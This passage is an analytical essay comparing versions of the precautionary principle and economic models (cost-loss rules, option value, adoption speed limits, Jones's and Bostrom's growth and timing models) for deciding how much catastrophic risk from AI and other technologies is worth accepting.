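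The rule "act on any possible risk to health" fails this test in the arsenic case because it rules out both limits. Suppose we act only on dangers that careful studies have confirmed. If researchers have studied arsenic closely, but the evidence that water companies close is only a few reported cases, the lower limit passes. So Steel escapes the objection too. This leaves some room to cheat, because a person who wants the lower limit can adjust the thresholds until it passes, and an opponent can do the same for the higher one. The consistency test can rule out a version of the principle that contradicts itself, but several incompatible versions may still pass.

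In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes repairing the precautionary principle by taking precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the danger.

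The first reason rests partly on multiplying a disaster's probability by its size. In his earlier article Sunstein says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths "deserves extremely serious attention". On average that is one death, so he apparently wants either to correct for our tendency to ignore remote dangers or to give large disasters extra weight. His rule avoids paralysis if we consider side effects as widely as he recommends, because the harm a precaution might do then counts against it. But the rule loses most of the principle's simplicity. It becomes cost-benefit analysis with extra insurance against disaster, and it gives no clear answer when both options could end in disaster.

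Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, argued with four co-authors in 2014 that cost-benefit analysis doesn't work for risks of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. If each round of a gamble carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 per cent. A good average return doesn't make up for this risk, because a ruined gambler can't keep playing. Taleb and his co-authors would reserve the precautionary principle for harm that could spread across the whole world and be impossible to undo, and apply it strictly there. They put genetically modified crops in this group and left nuclear power to ordinary analysis.

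This rule also doesn't apply to arsenic, so it avoids paralysis in everyday cases. For global risks the mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the risk is repeated and stays constant. If the danger starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every round, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1 in 500, however many rounds there are. Sunstein's objection also applies again whenever holding back could lead to ruin too, as with the virus laboratory that was a problem for Jonas's rule. And a person who always chose the option with the smaller chance of ruin would give up any amount of prosperity to reduce that chance even slightly.

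### Two rivals

Max More rejects the precautionary principle entirely and proposes a "proactionary principle" instead. Under this principle, the freedom to innovate is valuable in itself, and people who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof. They must rely on science rather than popular fear, count the benefits that people would lose, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

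More would count the closure of the water companies from the start, so Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to him. His principle has the opposite weakness to the strong principle, because it lets a new technology go ahead while the evidence is incomplete. For some dangers, such as a virus that spreads before anyone notices it, good evidence arrives only with the harm, so his principle suits them less well than it suits a new crop.

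Differential technological development is about the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For the virus laboratory, that could mean building fast vaccine production first and making risky viruses later, if at all.

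This proposal is more promising than a simple choice between yes and no. Speeding up protective technologies such as vaccines deprives hardly anyone of anything, so that half of the proposal avoids Sunstein's objection almost entirely. The objection still applies to slowing dangerous technologies, because doing so also delays their benefits. The proposal also assumes that someone can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Kurzweil's point that the same biotechnology tools can make a cure or a germ is a serious difficulty for that assumption.

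### One training run, several verdicts

Suppose a company wants to train an AI model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. Some experts put the chance of a worldwide catastrophe at 5 per cent, others put it at one in a million, and still others say any estimate would mean little. Waiting two years would give safety researchers more time, but it would delay medical research that the model could speed up, and a less careful rival that is one year behind could overtake the company.

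| Version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Rio** | The experts' disagreement is no excuse for postponing cost-effective safeguards, such as outside testing. Training may go ahead. |
| **Wingspread** | Training waits until the company meets its burden of proof. |
| **Gardiner** | Do not train, provided that people care little about the gains and that holding back secures a tolerable minimum. |
| **Steel** | Stop only if the reasoning that condemns training does not also condemn stopping. |
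| **Sunstein's catastrophe rule** | Pay for safeguards, and perhaps a delay, if they remove enough danger to justify their cost. |
| **Taleb and co-authors** | Do not train if global ruin is a realistic possibility, whatever the gains. |
| **More** | Train, unless critics can show that a restriction is worth what it costs. |
| **Differential development** | Put money into safety research and defences now, and hold training back until they are ready. |

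Stewart's list would split the Wingspread verdict further, into three possible requirements. The company might have to stop well short of the capabilities that worry the experts, train with the best safeguards available, or not train at all.

The rival matters at least as much as the disagreement among experts. If the company waits two years, the rival may train a similar model first and take less care. The worst outcome is then the same catastrophe whether the company waits or trains, so maximin gives no reason to wait. A stop by one company could also fail Steel's test, if giving a careless rival the lead is as plausible a route to disaster as training. Neither point counts against a stop that binds both companies. The case for safety research is stronger either way, since the company can publish it and the rival can use it. But some of that research may also speed up the race, because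 a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, takes a position close to Wingspread's on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with intelligence as flexible and wide-ranging as a human's. He says the precautionary principle does not prohibit AGI but places the burden of proof on its developers to show that the risks are manageable. He bases this on what he calls the principle's strongest formulation, but the wording he gives is close to Rio's, which contains no rule about the burden of proof. To support his conclusion, he would need to rely on the Wingspread statement or argue separately for placing the burden on developers.

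Klotz offers an argument for assuming danger until someone shows otherwise. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already built weapons that could destroy them. He concludes that nobody has established the long-term value of general intelligence. This is a fair reason to doubt that AGI is obviously good, but it is very weak evidence about a particular training run because it rests on a single species that has not died out. Klotz himself calls it suggestive and not conclusive.

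He also considers that intelligence could prevent an extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. He calls this the most compelling objection to his view, but discounts it partly because it is speculative. A precautionary argument can't easily discount it for that reason, because if a speculative danger is enough to put the burden of proof on developers, a speculative rescue should count in their favor. This is Sunstein's objection again.

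It is also unclear how a developer could meet the burden. Klotz thinks even an AGI with the right goals would be dangerous, because the danger comes from general intelligence itself. If so, a company could prove that its model has exactly the goals its makers intended and still not have shown that the risks are manageable. Unless regulators state in advance which tests would be enough, his rule could work as a ban even though he says it isn't one. Sunstein suggests a scale that would help, though he offers it for the weak version of the principle. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a duty to tell the public, and still stronger evidence legal controls. A company planning a training run would then know what it would have to do in response to each finding.

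## Decision models: when an uncertain warning is worth acting on

Sunstein's scale matches the response to the strength of the evidence, but a regulator still has to know how strong the evidence must be to justify paying for a particular precaution. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this from the early twentieth century. A town that grits its roads pays the same amount whether or not ice forms. If it doesn't grit, its expected loss is the damage from an icy night multiplied by the probability of ice. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that the town spends least in the long run if it grits whenever that expected loss exceeds the cost of gritting.

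In Richardson's model the precaution prevents all the damage. Most precautions against a new technology would prevent only part of it, so the rule becomes:

P(harm | warning) × loss avoided > cost of acting

Here P(harm | warning) is the probability of harm once someone has issued a warning.

### A warning that is usually wrong

Suppose engineers are working on 1,000 new technologies, and 2 per cent of them would each do 100 units of harm. Critics warn about 80 per cent of the harmful technologies and 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

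| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critics warn** | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| **Critics stay silent** | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 warnings are right, so P(harm | warning) is 16/212, or about 7.5 per cent. A precaution that halves the loss from 100 to 50 therefore avoids an average loss of about 3.8 per warning (7.5 per cent of 50). It is worth taking after a warning if it costs less than that, even though more than nine in ten warnings are wrong. If it costs 2, developers who took it after every warning would spend 424 and avoid harm worth 800.

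When critics stay silent, the probability of harm is 4/788, or about 0.5 per cent, and the precaution is worth only about 0.25. So a developer should always take a precaution that costs less than 0.25 and never take one that costs more than 3.8. The warning changes the best decision only when the cost is between those two figures.

Without critics, the cutoff would be 2 per cent of 50, which is 1. Between 1 and 3.8, a warning leads people to take a precaution they would otherwise skip, while between 0.25 and 1, the critics' silence lets people skip a precaution they would otherwise take. If critics are usually quiet about harmless technologies, their silence about a technology makes it reasonable to be less careful with it. People who complain that critics slow everything down tend to overlook this benefit.

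The value of a warning also depends on what precaution costs the person warned. Richardson measures a forecast's value as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. By that measure, the critics' warnings are worth 60 per cent of perfect ones to someone whose precaution costs 1, 39 per cent if it costs 2, and nothing if it costs 4. He recommends that forecasters give probabilities instead of a yes or no, so that each user can apply their own cutoff. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that harm follows about one time in ten when the forecaster says 10 per cent. The cutoffs he collects from earlier studies are mostly low. Raisin growers should protect their crop at a 3 per cent chance of rain, and road authorities should grit at a probability of about 12.5 per cent.

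Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same rule to Aesop's fable. They estimate that six villagers who run to the hill lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, while a wolf would take three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, which means that up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false and still be justified. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. If people do stop listening as false alarms mount up, the boy should wait until he is surer, but finding out how people actually respond requires experiments.

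The cost of acting includes the cost of any delay, so a warning that justifies a test costing 2 doesn't justify a moratorium costing 30. Even if the moratorium prevented the whole loss of 100, the probability of harm would have to be above 30 per cent to justify it. The rule applies only if people can put a number on each loss and care only about the average. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would pay somewhat more than 3.8.

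### Exaggeration as a cure for overindulgence

Defenders of alarm often say that developers take too little care because other people bear the harm, and that alarm restrains them. To test this argument with the same numbers, suppose a developer counts only 40 per cent of the harm. After an honest warning, he will pay at most 40 per cent of 3.8, or about 1.5, for the precaution. He will refuse one that costs 2, although it would avoid expected harm of 3.8.

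The honest warning still helps, because without it he would have paid at most 0.4. It gives him information he lacked without changing his incentives.

If the critics overstate the probability by a factor of 2.5, he believes it is 19 per cent. The exaggeration exactly offsets the harm he ignores, because 2.5 times 40 per cent is 100 per cent. If they overstate it by a factor of four, he believes it is 30 per cent and buys a precaution that costs 5 to avoid expected harm of only 3.8.

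| Warning | Most he will pay | Precaution costing 2 | Precaution costing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 1.5 | Refuses, wrongly | Refuses, rightly |
| **Overstated 2.5 times** | 3.8 | Buys, rightly | Refuses, rightly |
| **Overstated 4 times** | 6.0 | Buys, rightly | Buys, wrongly |

So some exaggeration can improve decisions. If precautions are equally likely to cost any amount from 0 to 10, exaggerating by a factor of less than four leads to better decisions on average than telling the truth, and exaggerating by more than that leads to worse ones.

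Because the warning is public, critics can't exaggerate to one developer alone. A more careful developer, who counts all the harm, will pay up to 9.4 for a precaution worth 3.8 if he believes the 2.5-fold version. If the less careful developer realises that critics always multiply by 2.5, he will divide by 2.5, and the most he will pay will fall back to 1.5. He may then also divide an accurate warning by 2.5, and end up less careful than if nobody had ever exaggerated.

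Economists have found similarly mixed results in models of climate agreements. *Information manipulation and climate agreements* models news media and campaigners who exaggerate the damage from climate change. After they exaggerate, more countries join an agreement and the world is better off, but the effect is ambiguous if we judge the practice before anyone knows how bad the damage is. Vosooghi and Caparrós, in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, study a scientific panel that can withhold evidence, and find that above a certain threshold the panel reveals everything it has.

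According to *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024), financial traders who overreact slightly to what they know can make everyone better off, because prices then reflect more of that knowledge. A slight overreaction helps only if traders were previously reacting too little, and does harm if they were already reacting too much. The same is true of developers and warnings, so the case for exaggerating warnings depends on how much harm developers ignore.

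Liability changes the developer's incentive directly. If a court would make him pay for the 60 per cent of the harm he otherwise ignores, an honest warning leads him to the right decision whatever the precaution costs, and nobody has to estimate how much he was ignoring. But liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth 10 that might cause a loss of 100 will still ignore at least 90 per cent of that loss.

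A warning can also deter people from good decisions. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) models someone who may have to defend a risky decision in court, before a judge who can verify only some of the evidence he had. More precise evidence always makes society better off if the judge can't verify it, but may make society worse off if the judge can, because it can upset the balance between deterring reckless decisions and discouraging sensible ones. A public warning is easy to prove in court, so its publication may lead a developer to drop a product he has good private reasons to think safe.

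A tax avoids the problem of bankruptcy because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. In the example, the regulator would charge him 60 per cent of the expected harm, which is about 4.5 without the precaution and 2.3 with it. Taking the precaution then saves him 2.3 in tax and 1.5 in harm he already counts, for the correct total of 3.8. But Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that such taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes. They propose that the regulator either release an AI system at once or first test it on a limited scale, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome for society.

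Exaggerating the danger is a poor substitute for any of these policies. Where none of them exists, exaggeration can work better than honesty for a time, but only with developers who ignore much of the harm and don't notice that the critics are exaggerating.

### What it is worth to wait

A regulator who can't decide today may be able to decide better next year. In 1974, papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry showed that being able to decide later has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible. People who leave a wild valley alone now can still develop it later, but they can't restore it once they have developed it. If they expect to learn more about its value, they should be more reluctant to develop it than a comparison of average gains and losses would suggest. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and even someone who doesn't mind risk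 should take it into account.

Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. It is worth +200 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = +80, so a regulator who had to decide today should approve it.

He could also wait a year for more research, which would reduce the value of every outcome by 5 per cent. Let *q* be the chance that the research reveals the harm if there is one. He bans the technology if the research reveals harm, avoiding the loss of 1,000, and approves it otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.95 × (80 + 100*q*), which is more than the 80 from approving immediately when *q* is above about 4 per cent. If waiting reduces values by 20 per cent instead, *q* has to be above 20 per cent.

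A very small chance of learning something can justify a delay that does little harm, even for a technology that looks beneficial on average. But a delay in which nobody learns anything is a pure loss, however frightening the danger. People who call for a pause should therefore be able to say what research would be done during it and which findings would change the decision.

By the same argument, the regulator should eventually stop waiting. If each year of delay costs 5 per cent and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing any harm, the probability of harm falls from 10 per cent to 2.6 per cent after four years without evidence of harm. A fifth year would cost slightly more than it was worth, so the regulator should then approve the technology.

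In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied harms that build up with use, such as pollution, and showed that the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution. People who will soon know more can respond better later, which is a reason to worry less today. Whether they should take more precautions or fewer depends on their attitude to risk.

### Adopting a technology slowly

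*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology is. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none is coming.

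A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output it would gain today exceeds the product of the chance that the disaster arrives now, the chance that the sector would then be stuck, and the loss from being stuck. This is the cost-loss rule again, with the lost output as the cost of precaution. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. The others should follow, slowly to begin with and then faster as confidence grows.

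Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. A disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector, compared with almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

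In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows as fast as the technology does, and most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. As the growth rate rises towards the rate at which people discount the future, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

They present the example as a simple one, and its long delays shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Part of the delay has little to do with danger, because the two technologies start out equally good and switching brings no gain at first. With the lower growth figure, their formula implies even the safest sector should wait about 18 years. The odd result about growth depends on damage that exceeds everything the technology produces in a sector. If the damage is smaller than that, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

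Their result about private companies is more robust. Companies that count only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct both mistakes, but the regulator would need to know a great deal about each sector. A single tax across all sectors delays adoption without changing its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the others choose freely.

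### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's danger over time, even if no one uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn only by using the technology.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year and has a 25 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 50 a year. The expected loss in the first year is 2.5, but a year of full use would show whether the technology is harmful. People would then drop it if it is, and otherwise gain another 10 in the second year. Ignoring discounting, the second year is worth 7.5 on average, which is more than the first year's expected loss, so the trial is worth making. In this case the regulator's uncertainty is a reason to allow the technology,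 because using it would resolve that uncertainty.

That works only if people can drop the technology. If they can't, a regulator who would otherwise have approved it should begin on a smaller scale, while one who would have refused may want to allow a little use in order to learn. Gans compares each situation with one in which nobody can learn anything:

| How people learn | If they can reverse the decision | If they can't |
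|---|---|---|
| **By using the technology** | Adopt faster | Slower if it looks good on average, possibly faster if it looks bad |
| **In the laboratory** | No change | Slower if it looks good on average, no change if it looks bad |

The technology worth +200 or −1,000 belongs in the bottom right of the table. It looked good on average, nobody could withdraw it, and research alone could reveal the harm, so waiting was the better choice.

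Which row applies depends on the type of harm. Laboratories can test a drug or a building material fairly well before release. Gans thinks laboratory tests are much less useful when the harm depends on how people adapt. An early trial of AI in schools might show students losing motivation because AI had made assessment harder, but miss the benefits of personal tuition that appear years later. A trial of a social media algorithm might find no harm but miss the algorithm's wider effects.

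Gans makes a good case for trying things out when the harms are of this kind. He has in mind harms like those people feared from earlier information technology, which he separates from catastrophic risk. Like Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, his model covers only mistakes that people survive. A critic of a dangerous technology and an enthusiast for a useful one can therefore both be right about how people learn, if they mean different harms.

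### The reasoning behind a speed limit

With many technologies, people learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both in the model behind their adaptive speed limit, the cap on a technology's scale that a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A side effect may appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough, so either a large short trial or a small long one could miss it.

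The regulator sets the cap by asking what he would do if he ran the company with only his current knowledge. The company probably knows more, since it may have seen test results that he hasn't, but it cares less than he does about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that society does at least as well under this cap as it would if the regulator ran the company. This holds whatever else the company learns and however lopsided its interests are, and no other policy offers a better guarantee.

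To see why, suppose the cap is 40 units and the company stops at 25 because of something it has discovered. In the model, the company gives gains at least as much weight relative to losses as society does, so if stopping is worthwhile for the company, it is also worthwhile for society. The company's private knowledge can therefore keep it below the cap only when slowing is a good idea, and the cap prevents it from going above 40.

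The second theorem addresses the problem that a regulator may later have good reason to change the policy it announces today. A company that expects this may speed up or hold back just to influence the new policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that keeps the guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, always by the same rule. Their earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), led to a fixed tax combined with an adjustable quota.

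These results depend on strong assumptions. The company must never be more cautious than society, but it may well be if it fears for its reputation, or if rivals copy its inventions and take most of the profit. It might then stop at 25 when society would be better off at 40, and a cap can't make it continue. The company must also know at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap completely. The model contains only one company, so it leaves out foreign rivals that ignore the cap. It also leaves out the reversible trials that Gans favours, because nobody in the model can reduce a technology's scale.

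Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a regulator has another reason to go slowly if doing so also gives people time to build defences. They show that their results still hold in that case, though the cap is different.

They also comment on the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Writing in June 2026, they say it seems "premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems had not done significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The first reason has little bearing on whether the pause was a good idea. In the earlier example, nine technologies in ten turn out to be safe, but delaying all ten by a year is still worthwhile if the delay does little harm and has a fair chance of revealing the danger in the tenth. The second reason is a much better argument against the pause if people learned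 more by building the systems than they would have learned in six months without them.

### Unknown base rates and unlimited losses

All these models start from a probability, which in the example of the 1,000 technologies was the base rate of 2 per cent. The answer depends heavily on it. A warning from the critics multiplies the odds of harm by four, because critics are four times as likely to warn about a harmful technology as about a harmless one. With a base rate of 10 per cent, a warning raises the probability of harm to 31 per cent, and the precaution is worth 15. With a base rate of 0.2 per cent, a warning raises the probability to only 0.8 per cent, and the precaution is worth 0.4. The precaution costs 2, so it is worth taking only if the base rate is above about 1 per cent.

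Weather forecasters can use records of thousands of past nights to estimate how often roads freeze. Nobody has a comparable record for technologies that might end civilisation, so nobody can say how often critics of such technologies are right. People whose estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a hundred may be reasoning correctly from different starting points.

Counting the critics doesn't help much either. Two critics who reach the same conclusion from separate evidence multiply the odds by 16, which would raise a 2 per cent risk to about 25 per cent, but a second critic who has only read the first adds nothing. Most people who sign an open letter fall somewhere between these two cases.

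The arithmetic also breaks down when the possible loss has no limit. Suppose someone claims that a technology has a one in a billion chance of causing a loss of 1,000 trillion, in units where an ordinary disaster is a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 1 million, far larger than any other expected loss in the example. Almost any precaution would be justified, and anyone could raise the figure by imagining something worse. Acemoglu and Lensman's limiting case, in which adoption falls to zero, is a milder example of huge stakes dominating a calculation. They have to assume that growth stays below the discount rate, since otherwise the value of the future would be infinite.

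Someone who shares RWallace's fear of stagnation can assign a similarly vast loss to slowing technology, and the result then depends on which of the two invented numbers is larger.

One response is to ignore any probability below, say, one in a million, but this would allow a thousand activities that each carried a risk of one in two million and together carried a risk of about 1 in 2,000. Another response is to put a ceiling on the loss. If the ceiling is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, a one in a billion chance of it amounts to 8 expected deaths, which a regulator can compare with other dangers. This ceiling gives no weight to later generations, which Jonas would never have accepted. A ceiling on gains matters too. In the economist Charles Jones's growth model, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, whether to use a dangerous AI at all depends heavily on whether there is an upper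 limit to how much good extra consumption can do.

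## Growth models: how much risk of catastrophe the gains could justify

The decision models took the benefits of a technology as given. Growth models estimate those benefits from how much richer people would become, or how much longer they would live, and how much they would value those gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones uses such a model to ask what risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

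### Richer people have more to lose

Jones imagines a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and can use AI for as many years as he likes. While he uses it, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everybody. When he stops, the danger ends and consumption stops growing.

The planner has to compare consumption with survival. Jones values a year of life at about six times average annual consumption per person, based on what people are willing to pay to avoid small risks of death. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. Since AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, the planner goes ahead with it.

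As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, because they have a better life to lose and less need for an extra dollar. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, a 1 per cent risk cancels out 10 per cent growth, and the planner should stop. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. Jones uses a standard formula for the wellbeing *u* that a person gets from consumption *c*:

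u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here ū is a constant that sets the value of being alive, and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply the curve flattens. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the last term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, the formula gives these results:

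| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption when the planner stops | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (log utility)** | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The ceiling explains most of the difference. With γ at 2, if life today scores 6, a life of infinite wealth scores only 7. A planner choosing between today's living standards for ever and a gamble on infinite wealth would therefore refuse the gamble if the chance of extinction were more than one in seven.

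Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3 for ordinary decisions about saving and insurance, but nobody has observed how people value becoming 55 times richer. Accepting a one in three chance of extinction depends on assuming that the fifth doubling of income is as welcome as the first. If later doublings are less welcome, the lower figures for acceptable risk are more plausible.

The results are also sensitive to the yearly risk. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, it would outweigh the growth from the start, and the planner would never use AI. If it were 0.5 per cent, the planner with log utility would use AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50 per cent. Lowering a technology's yearly risk can therefore lead people to accept more risk overall, because they use it for longer.

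### Longer lives change the answer

Jones finds that even planners with a high γ, who are otherwise cautious, should accept a risk of extinction of about 25 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose people discount the future by 1 per cent a year out of impatience, on top of a 1 per cent annual chance of dying. Their future is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate to 0.5 per cent raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. If *x* is the risk of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *x*) × 67 is more than 50, so *x* must be below about 25 per cent. Consumption doesn't appear in this calculation. People benefit less and less from extra consumption, but here an extra year of life is worth as much as any other, apart from the discount.

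So the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth. It also depends on whether people could get the same medical advances more safely, for example from narrower AI systems built for biology. Jones's model doesn't include that option, because its planner can only use AI or stop.

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) adds the option of paying to make AI safer. He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than annual output per person. Spread over 20 years, that sum would justify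 spending about 5 per cent of output a year.

That sum assumes the money would remove the whole risk. Jones builds a model in which spending may be more or less effective, and in most of his cases the best amount is still at least 1 per cent of output a year, even if people care nothing for future generations. The best amount could be far smaller if spending does little to reduce the risk. Jones's result is a reason to take warnings about AI seriously, but not a reason to slow its development, since a country could spend the money while development continues.

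Another limitation of the 2024 model is that the yearly danger never changes, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. Houlden extended the model in 2024 and corrected the extension in August 2025. The extension adds growth from sources other than AI and lets people make AI safer by pausing or investing in safety.

Both additions make waiting more attractive. With ordinary growth, people who pause still get richer, and in Jones's model richer people are less willing to accept the risk. With γ at 2, about 23 years of growth at 2 per cent would make them rich enough to reject the original trade-off of 10 per cent growth for a 1 per cent yearly risk. A pause that also reduces the danger could make AI worth using later.

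### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) applies the argument about longer lives to a more extreme case. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is better compared to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than to Russian roulette. A person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes.

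He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. These people have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

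Suppose that launching superintelligence brings a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The same calculation gave 25 per cent for Jones's halved death rate, and the limits differ because the assumed gains in life differ.

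The 97 per cent figure assumes that a cure for ageing works for everyone and arrives almost at once. It also assumes that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom later relaxes the second assumption with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, which lowers the limit only to about 93 per cent in this simple choice. That coefficient is far below the values Jones uses for consumption. Researchers estimated it from how people value extra years within ordinary lifespans, so it is weak evidence about how anyone would value a 1,200th year of life.

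### When to launch

Society can usually delay a risky technology until it is safer, just as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people die of ordinary causes at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

A simplified rule shows how this works. It is an illustration that ignores the value of the years before launch. Let *m* be the yearly death rate and *r* the yearly rate of safety progress. If people wait another year when the risk is *P*, they reduce the risk by about *rP*. But a share *m* of them die during the year, and each of these people loses a 1 − *P* chance of a much longer life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rP* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*), so people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

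P = m / (m + r)

With *m* at 2.5 per cent and *r* at 20 per cent, they should launch once the risk has fallen to about 11 per cent. If the risk starts at 30 per cent, that takes ln(0.30/0.111)/0.20, or about five years. At the start, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points, while the loss from delay is equivalent to fewer than 2. After about five years, the gain from waiting longer equals the loss.

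If *r* is only 5 per cent, the launch point rises to 33 per cent, so people should launch at once, because waiting saves fewer lives than it costs. If safety research is very quick, with *r* at 230 per cent, they should wait until the risk is about 1 per cent, but that takes less than a year and a half. The longest waits come in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his full model:

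| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

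The published version gives 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and Bostrom's formula also gives the longer wait.

In Bostrom's model, very slow safety progress is a reason to build the technology at once, because he counts only people now alive, and most of them will die before the research succeeds. This result is the hardest to accept, since people who expect safety research to achieve almost nothing usually conclude that the technology should not be built.

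That advice depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3 per cent a year, centuries of extra life lose most of their value. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no safety progress, this discounting changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch now.

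Even the more cautious versions justify a large risk. When Bostrom includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion, he finds that people facing a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should wait 8.4 years before launching, when the chance of killing everyone would still be about one in five.

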